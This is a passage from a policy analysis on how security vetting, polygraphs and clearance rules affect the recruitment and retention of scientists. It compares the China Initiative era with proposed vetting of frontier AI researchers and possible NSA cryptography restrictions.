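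Anderson, Salgado and Hülsheger (2010), in *Applicant Reactions in Selection*, found a similar order in studies from 17 countries. The honesty tests in this research are usually questionnaires about theft, rule-breaking and attitudes to dishonesty, not polygraphs. Applicants might dislike them because, like polygraphs, they treat an applicant as a possible wrongdoer and have no obvious connection to the skills needed for the job. A polygraph adds physical discomfort and an examiner who may challenge the answers, so applicants are unlikely to like it better.

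People who thought a selection process was fair also tended to find the employer more attractive and to say they would accept an offer or recommend the employer to others. These links were moderate. There was much less evidence on what applicants then did, because most researchers measured only attitudes and intentions. Many participants were students rating a description of a test, with no job at stake.

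In studies that measured behavior, applicants' reactions to the hiring process generally predicted what they did less well than what they intended to do. This is to be expected, because pay, location and the work itself can easily outweigh a few unpleasant hours. An applicant may dislike an honesty test but still badly want the job, and another may enjoy every interview but get a better offer elsewhere. Applications to the border agency tripled during years when most people who took its polygraph failed, which is consistent with this pattern.

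Scientists with several offers might be more sensitive, because they can turn down a job over a mild dislike and still have others to choose from. An applicant with only one offer will tolerate a lot. The meta-analyses therefore give reason to expect some withdrawals, especially among the most sought-after candidates, but they don't provide a withdrawal rate the laboratories could use for planning.

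### Chinese-origin researchers and the China Initiative

The most relevant survey of scientists is about fear of prosecution. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Prosecutors also charged university researchers with hiding Chinese funding or positions, often on grant forms, and several of those cases failed. The department ended the program in February 2022.

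Between December 2021 and March 2022, the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the China Initiative, surveyed scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Caught in the Crossfire*, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Of the 1,304 respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent intended to avoid applying for more.

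The percentages may be too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole, because the sponsor had a clear position and frightened or angry scientists had more reason to respond than colleagues who had barely noticed the initiative. But only a very unrepresentative sample would produce numbers like these from a group with little anxiety, so the survey is strong evidence that fear was widespread, even if the exact percentages are less certain.

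"Thought about leaving" is also a weak measure, because it counts a professor who once briefly considered moving to Singapore the same as one negotiating a contract in Beijing. Avoiding grants is easier to act on, since it does not require a family to move, so it may better indicate how investigations change behavior. However, respondents were still reporting an intention, and nobody had matched their answers to later grant applications.

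Xie and colleagues separately tracked departures using the institutions that scientists listed on their published papers. They counted a move when a Chinese-origin researcher's address changed from an American institution to a Chinese one, and found that such moves increased steadily. According to an early version of the count, which The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022, more than 1,400 scientists moved in 2021, about a fifth more than the year before.

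Departures did rise, whereas no one has shown a similar rise due to the polygraph at the weapons laboratories. But the 1,400 departures were a small share of the many thousands of Chinese-origin scientists working in the United States, far below 61 percent. The two figures also cover different people, since the survey was limited to faculty and the count included any scientist who published, including young researchers who may always have planned to go home.

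The cause of the increase is uncertain too. Moves to China were already becoming more common before 2018, as Chinese universities offered better laboratories and salaries. The pandemic then separated families and coincided with a wave of violence against Asian Americans, which also made scientists feel unsafe. Publication records lag behind moves by a year or more, so a scientist who appeared in the 2021 count may have decided to leave well before then. A comparison with researchers from other countries would help separate the effect of the initiative from that of the pandemic, but not from that of the growing attraction of Chinese universities.

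The survey measured fear of investigation, not of vetting. These professors mostly did open research, and their jobs did not require a clearance or a polygraph. They feared that the government would treat an ordinary collaboration or a mistake on a form as a crime. Clearance applicants have a similar reason to worry, because their forms ask about foreign contacts and a false answer can be a crime. But applicants choose to enter the process and can stop, unlike a professor under investigation.

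That difference makes the 61 percent an unreliable forecast for any vetting requirement. The survey is more useful for predicting who would be most reluctant. Scientists with family or colleagues in China had reason to expect harsher treatment than others under the same rule, as did Chinese applicants to Los Alamos around 1999, when their numbers fell.

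## Vetting of frontier AI researchers, 2024 to December 2026

In 2026, researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, were in roughly the same position as the JPL scientists in 2007. Their employers vetted them, but the job did not normally require a government investigation, and officials were considering whether to require one for some of the work. Nobody has published a count of AI researchers who left, or never applied, because of vetting. The best available evidence is what the companies do, what officials have proposed, what the law allows, and how closely AI researchers resemble the scientists in the earlier cases.

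### The companies' own checks

AI companies have begun to copy intelligence agencies and hire from them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published in November 2026. Anthropic had recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. It told the newspaper that it vetted personnel strictly, controlled access and monitored for insider threats. OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) sits on its board. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

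Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there, and warned that states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. An identity check can stop a fake applicant without any questions about debts, drugs or relatives, but it does not help against pressure on an employee whose parents live abroad. The measures that might detect such pressure are much more intrusive.

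Researchers who work under these rules evidently accept their employer's building access controls and network monitoring, but they might not accept a federal investigator interviewing their former landlords. Those who dislike one company's monitoring can also move to a rival, but a government rule that covered the whole industry would still apply to them.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The assistance they offered could include help with the companies' personnel vetting. The memorandum also ordered agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring AI specialists into government and to start a reserve of outside experts, so the government was trying to recruit from the same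 small group of people it might soon investigate.

### The June export order and graduated vetting

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed an export license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. It also stopped its foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the order on June 30.

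This is the closest thing so far to a trial of excluding non-citizens at a frontier AI company. But it lasted only 18 days, too short for most people to find another job, and the company was negotiating throughout. Even if nobody resigned, that would be poor evidence of how many people would leave under a permanent ban.

In July, Khawam and Schnabel proposed an alternative to exclusion in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They started from the rule in American export law that showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defense contractors and chip makers have been subject to this rule for decades. Companies manage it with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and on what conditions.

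Their version for AI companies would match the vetting to the harm an employee could do. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. The company would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any stored file.

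The proposal would probably drive away fewer people than a general rule because most staff would barely notice it. But it would be hardest on the researchers who already have most reason to worry. The export rule that Khawam and Schnabel take as a model is based on regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with people there, not on nationality alone. A Chinese-born researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every year would meet both criteria, however loyal she was. Surveys had already found widespread fear of federal investigation among Chinese-origin scientists.

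Some people could not qualify for the work through vetting. Chinese nationals have no license exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries, so their employer would have to apply for a license for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waited. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse such applications. Khawam and Schnabel would exclude these researchers from certain weapons-related tests but let them keep using the models.

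California law is another obstacle. Employers there that pay an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not hand a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive roles.

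Either change would make vetting easier for the employer and riskier for the employee. A researcher who can read the report can point out that it confuses him with someone else, but if the company receives only a recommendation against access, he may never learn what to correct. The weapons scientists of 1999 similarly feared that an innocent person could come under suspicion and be unable to clear it up.

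### Clearances for cryptography research

The NSA's interest in AI companies grew out of their work on mathematics. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public.

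On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering several restrictions (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and companies would limit what their customers could do. The agency had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters' two anonymous sources did not establish whether these would be formal rules, how many people they would cover or who would enforce them.

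The effect of a rule could depend greatly on how many people it covers. A rule for the few dozen people who look for flaws in encryption would be one of the narrowest vetting requirements described so far. If "sensitive cryptography work" included training any model capable of it, the rule could cover most of a company's research staff, because the same general mathematical ability used to prove theorems can be used to attack a cipher. The Energy Department's 1999 plan was similarly ambiguous, and estimates of how many people it covered ranged from a few hundred to 13,000.

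Governments often require clearances for private employees on secret government contracts, but Reuters noted that they have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A mathematician at an AI company may use published algorithms and her employer's own computers. She would need a clearance because of what she might discover, whereas the weapons scientists needed one to see secrets the government already held.

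#### Did the companies stop their research?

Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its sources said Google's work had nearly stopped since November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were also adding safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies did not announce a pause, and they cited with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

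These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The joint statement contains no denial of the pauses, although The New York Times had reported them two days earlier. Both companies said they were consulting the government about what to disclose and declined to publish exact timelines. Safeguards on internal models could also halt much of the research in practice, since the researchers use those models to do it. VandeHei likewise reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The evidence for the request is therefore good, but the evidence for the extent of the pause comes mainly from Reuters' two sources. Google did not sign the joint statement or answer Reuters' questions.

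The pause makes the effect of clearances harder to measure later. Reuters reported that AI researchers and cryptographers were already frustrated that they could not work, but it did not report that anyone had threatened to resign over vetting. If several leave Anthropic in 2027, they may have left because of the clearance rule, because they were tired of waiting to do their jobs, or because the company's recent share listing had made them rich enough to stop working. To separate these causes, a company would need records of departures among its cryptographers before the pause and among similar mathematicians whose work continued.

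### What the polygraph law allows

The NSA polygraphs its own applicants, but Reuters mentioned only clearances for AI staff, and the agency could require a clearance without a polygraph. An AI company cannot start its own polygraph program, because the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie-detector test. These employers also may not punish an employee or reject an applicant for refusing one. Employees cannot sign away these protections in a contract.

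The most relevant exception for an AI company covers investigations of a specific loss, such as stolen trade secrets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Exemptions*, the company may ask only employees who had access to what was stolen and whom it reasonably suspects of involvement to take a polygraph test, and it must explain its reasons in writing at least 48 hours ahead. If someone copied a model's weights, the company could ask a suspected engineer to take a test, but it could not test the whole team to find out whether anything had leaked.

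Another exemption allows private security firms to polygraph applicants for jobs protecting assets such as proprietary information. A security guard at an AI laboratory could therefore have faced a test that the law forbids the laboratory to give its researchers.

The federal government has much more freedom to test. For intelligence and counterintelligence purposes, the 1988 Act lets it test the employees of any NSA contractor and anyone assigned to a space where sensitive cryptologic information is produced or stored for the agency. It can also test contract staff at any federal agency if their duties involve Top Secret information. Separate exemptions cover contractors of the Defense Department, the FBI and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons program, which is why the Act did not stop the testing that began in 1999. Under all of these provisions, only the government may run the tests,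 not the contractor.

Much would therefore depend on how the NSA wrote its rules. If an AI company did code-breaking research under an NSA contract, the Act would not prevent the agency from polygraphing the researchers. The exemptions mostly describe people who work for the government under contract or in its secure spaces, so they fit less well if the agency barred uncleared people from research that the company paid for itself. A researcher who refused a test in that situation might have a legal case, while one at a contractor almost certainly would not.

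### Why excluding non-citizens is a different loss

Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, ordinarily limits security clearances to US citizens. An agency with a compelling reason can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a specific project. The agency must be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life, and cannot show them anything that the United States would not release to their own government. These conditions would almost certainly exclude a Chinese cryptographer, though a British one might qualify for some work.

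A clearance rule is stricter than the June export order for permanent residents. Export rules generally do not treat them as foreign persons, so a researcher with a green card could keep working with controlled technology. To get a clearance, the same researcher would first have to become a citizen, which usually takes at least five years of permanent residence.

If a citizen refuses vetting, the employer or the government can try to change their mind by narrowing the questions, speeding up the investigation, raising the salary or dropping the polygraph. None of this helps someone who is ineligible. The rule would exclude a French mathematician who was willing to answer every question, and it would do so on the first day, whereas refusals might come gradually over several years.

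Attrition rates count someone who resigns over a clearance, but an ineligible researcher may stay at the company and move from cryptography to another kind of mathematics without appearing in any statistics. Los Alamos had both problems around 1999, when the ban on new foreign scientists affected unclassified research that the polygraph did not affect.

Reuters reported that AI companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One of its sources said the government might classify the work of non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to see it. Those cryptographers would be among the people who knew most about the weaknesses the rule was meant to keep secret, and if it led them to go home or join a foreign company, they would take that knowledge abroad.

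The number of ineligible people is uncertain, and the companies do not publish their own figures. A Just Security article cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them will have become citizens, and some Americans studied abroad, so the share who could not get a clearance must be lower. The same article reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences including NeurIPS 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. That figure covers researchers worldwide, but it is a reasonable guide to where the companies recruit.

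### How AI researchers differ from the weapons scientists

The 1999 polygraph order applied to a workforce that had already been screened by citizenship. Nearly all foreign citizens at Los Alamos did unclassified research, and the designers who protested held Q clearances. At an AI company, citizens and non-citizens work on the same models, often on the same team, so a clearance rule would first have to separate them.

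The weapons scientists had also agreed to secrecy when they joined, and many asked for more background investigations instead of the polygraph. AI researchers have accepted commercial secrecy. They work in restricted offices and cannot publish everything they find, but most never agreed to let the government decide who may read their results. This makes them similar to the JPL staff, most of whom eventually complied with the new checks.

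A senior laboratory scientist in 2000 could earn about 50 percent more at a private company, so staying was already a sacrifice. AI researchers, by contrast, work for the companies that pay best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Pay on that scale could make researchers either more or less willing to accept vetting. Employees who must stay several more years to receive their shares have a strong reason to comply. But those who have already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign on principle, which very few weapons designers could do.

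AI researchers can easily find other employers, at least for now. A bomb designer who left Los Alamos could go to Livermore, where the same polygraph rule applied, or give up the specialty. A mathematician who leaves Anthropic can go to OpenAI, Google, a start-up, a hedge fund or a university. If the NSA's rules applied to the whole American industry, she could not avoid them by moving between the big companies, and her realistic alternatives would be other kinds of AI work or a job abroad. An industry-wide rule might therefore cause fewer resignations from any one company than a rule at that company alone, but more people might leave the country or the field.

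An AI company can also more easily keep people who refuse vetting. Browne could not promise unclassified jobs to thousands of weapons scientists whose skills were tied to secret work. A cryptographer at an AI company can probably move to pure mathematics or software security, as long as the rule stays narrow.

Attachment to the mission is harder to compare. Many weapons scientists saw their work as service to the country, which is partly why they found the polygraph insulting. AI researchers have a wider mix of motives. Someone who joined to prevent dangerous uses of AI may regard strict vetting for access to model weights as obviously sensible, while a colleague who chose a private company specifically to avoid working for a military or intelligence agency could react very differently.

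### What AI staff have said and done about military work

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the best-known survey of American AI professionals on government work in 2020. Most respondents felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, though a minority was hostile. Respondents were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. The survey was small and predates both ChatGPT and the rapid growth of today's frontier companies. It also didn't cover attitudes toward being investigated, and a person who favors defense research can still object to an inquiry into their friends.

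Far more Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven than resigned over it. Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed the letter, which asked the company to withdraw, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned, or roughly three for every thousand signatures.

The ratio of resignations to signatures is a poor guide to other cases because most of the signers never had to choose whether to leave. Google announced within weeks that it would not renew the contract, which removed the reason to resign. Signing the letter also did not commit anyone to leaving. A dozen resignations together with a policy change may be a bigger effect than a hundred resignations that management ignores.

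Google did not concede as quickly in a later dispute at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. The Financial Times later reported a handful of resignations in London. Here too, many more people signed than left, although employees who disliked the contracts could usually avoid working on them. A clearance requirement is harder to ignore because it applies to each person who does the restricted work.

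### An illustration with 100 researchers

Attrition figures from the weapons laboratories can be applied to a hypothetical team of 100 AI researchers who all newly need clearances. Browne said overall attrition at Los Alamos had not appreciably changed, which would mean no added departures. At the high end, attrition in some computing groups reached 11 or 12 percent, compared with a traditional 4 percent. If the clearance rule caused a rise of that size, 7 or 8 more researchers would leave each year.

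| Invented team of 100 | Researchers lost |
|---|---|
| Added departures, if attrition stays the same | 0 a year |
| Added departures, if attrition rises from 4% to 11 or 12% | 7 or 8 a year |
| Non-citizens who cannot get a clearance (assumed) | 35, at once |

The first two lines are not forecasts. Browne's statement covered a whole laboratory, so it could have been true even if a small group had serious losses. The computing groups were losing people to a technology boom, so attributing the whole gap to vetting would almost certainly overstate its effect.

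Normal turnover at AI companies is also much higher than 4 percent. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job moves, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires and 67 percent of OpenAI's were still there after two years. If people left at a steady pace, that would be about 11 percent a year at Anthropic and 18 percent at OpenAI. These figures cover all kinds of staff and are more than a year old, but they suggest that turnover that counted as a crisis at Sandia would be ordinary at an AI company. In a team that normally loses 15 people out of 100, chance commonly moves the total by 3 or 4, so a manager would probably miss 2 extra departures but might notice 7.

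The last line of the table is based on a guess that half of the researchers in Georgetown's 70 percent are citizens, which leaves 35 who are not. Those 35 would lose access even if everyone on the team approved of the rule. Only the other 65 could choose whether to comply, so the high figure for added departures would fall from 7 or 8 a year to about 5.

On these assumptions, the project would lose seven times as many people to ineligibility in the first year as to refusals in the worst case. A different guess would change the size of the gap, but ineligibility would probably still be the larger loss. If only 15 of the 100 researchers were non-citizens, the rule would still exclude more than twice as many people at once as the 6 or 7 who might resign over it in a year.

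A narrow rule would change the result far more. If only 10 members of the team worked on cryptography, with the same mix of citizenship as the whole team, the rule would exclude 3 or 4 of them. If the company moved those people to other projects, its cryptography group would be weaker but its attrition rate would look normal.

### Will they leave or put up with it?

Critics of strict rules mostly expect talent to go abroad. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that sweeping restrictions and exclusion by nationality would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. He favors safeguards limited to clearly defined sensitive fields. Khawam and Schnabel point out that China is the main alternative destination and is recruiting hard. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that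 Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

These are good arguments against excluding non-citizens, but much weaker evidence that American citizens would resign over a clearance requirement, which none of the three explicitly predicts. Soghoian's point would hold even if every researcher in the United States complied, because the government would still not control researchers in other countries.

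People who expect researchers to tolerate vetting can point to the companies' own checks, which have not caused any reported exodus, and to the many firms that manage foreign staff under export controls. Altman said on a podcast in December that the government was right to decide who may see code-breaking research, and he called encryption a special case. He was speaking as an employer who has to get along with the NSA, and his researchers would be the ones who had to list their foreign friends. But his position would make it harder for a protest to spread than in 1999, when the laboratory directors openly shared their scientists' worries.

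Both camps largely agree that the scope of the rule matters. Simon wants safeguards only in defined sensitive areas, and Khawam and Schnabel want the heaviest vetting only for people with the most dangerous access. The 1999 protests fit this view, since Browne thought anxiety at Los Alamos eased once Richardson cut the number of people to be tested. But the companies have reason to doubt that a narrow rule will stay narrow, because Congress widened the Energy Department's program less than a year after that cut.

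Delay may be the more immediate problem. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. An initial Top Secret clearance for a defense industry applicant takes 243 days on average. The NSA has not said which clearance level it would require, and it might let people start work on a preliminary decision. But at the average pace, a cryptographer could wait more than twice as long as the estimated American lead before starting work. Some would look for another job in the meantime, including people who had no objection to the vetting itself.
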